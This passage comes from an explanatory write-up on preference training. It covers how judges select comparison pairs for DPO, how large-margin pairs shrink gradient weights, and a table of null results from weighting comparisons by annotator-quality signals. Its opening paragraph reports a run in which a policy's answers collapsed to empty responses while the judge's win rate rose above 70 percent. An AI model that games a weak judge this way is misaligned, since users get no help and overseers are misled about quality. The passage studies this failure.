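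Win rates can hide such a collapse. In one run with Beaver, Gemma's answers initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate had risen above 70 percent, presumably because an empty answer can't be harmful. Selection may help protect a fragile policy when the judge is easy to fool, but a better judge also prevented the collapse. Even with random pairs, neither Skywork nor GPT-5-mini caused a large loss of accuracy.

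Choosing pairs with large margins may partly explain why selection didn't raise win rates. The policy already firmly ranks a pair with a margin of 3. If the judge agrees with that ranking, DPO gives the pair's gradient a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, so the label has little effect. If the judge disagrees, the weight is 0.95, which helps if the judge is right and does harm if it's wrong.

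These results don't rule out every kind of selection. Oh and colleagues tested one method, on policies with at most 7 billion parameters, and neither of its steps uses the judge's uncertainty. A method that selected pairs unfamiliar to the judge, or pairs covering many kinds of prompt, could do better.

### Weighting comparisons by reliability

A milder option is to keep every comparison and give the more reliable ones more weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) tested this on six preference datasets, using more than ten signals that might indicate how reliable a comparison is. The table gives the best signal for each dataset and the change in log loss from weighting.

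| Dataset | Best signal | Size of change in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Agreement with other judges | 0.0002 |
| PRISM | Annotator's English proficiency | 0.0001 |
| Chatbot Arena, original | Consistency on the same pair | Worse |
| UltraFeedback | Agreement across rating dimensions | Worse |
| Chatbot Arena, 140,000 votes | Language and annotator fatigue | 0.0001 |
| OASST1 | Number of reviews and language | 0.0000 |

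In four datasets, the effect was statistically equivalent to zero, meaning Li could rule out a change of more than 0.005 in either direction. In the other two, even the best signal made results worse.

The formula for the value of weighted labels suggests why. If a signal splits the comparisons into halves that are 80 and 85 percent accurate, equal weights already achieve 99.4 percent of the value that ideal weights would. In the earlier example, where the two groups were 55 and 85 percent accurate, equal weights achieved only 71 percent. Weighting is worthwhile only if the signal separates nearly uninformative labels from good ones, and an annotator's English proficiency or fatigue probably doesn't.

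None of the signals in the table is a judge's own probability for the pair, and Li didn't train a policy. The null results are therefore evidence against weighting by general signs of annotator quality, but they don't show whether a well-calibrated judge probability would be a better weight.
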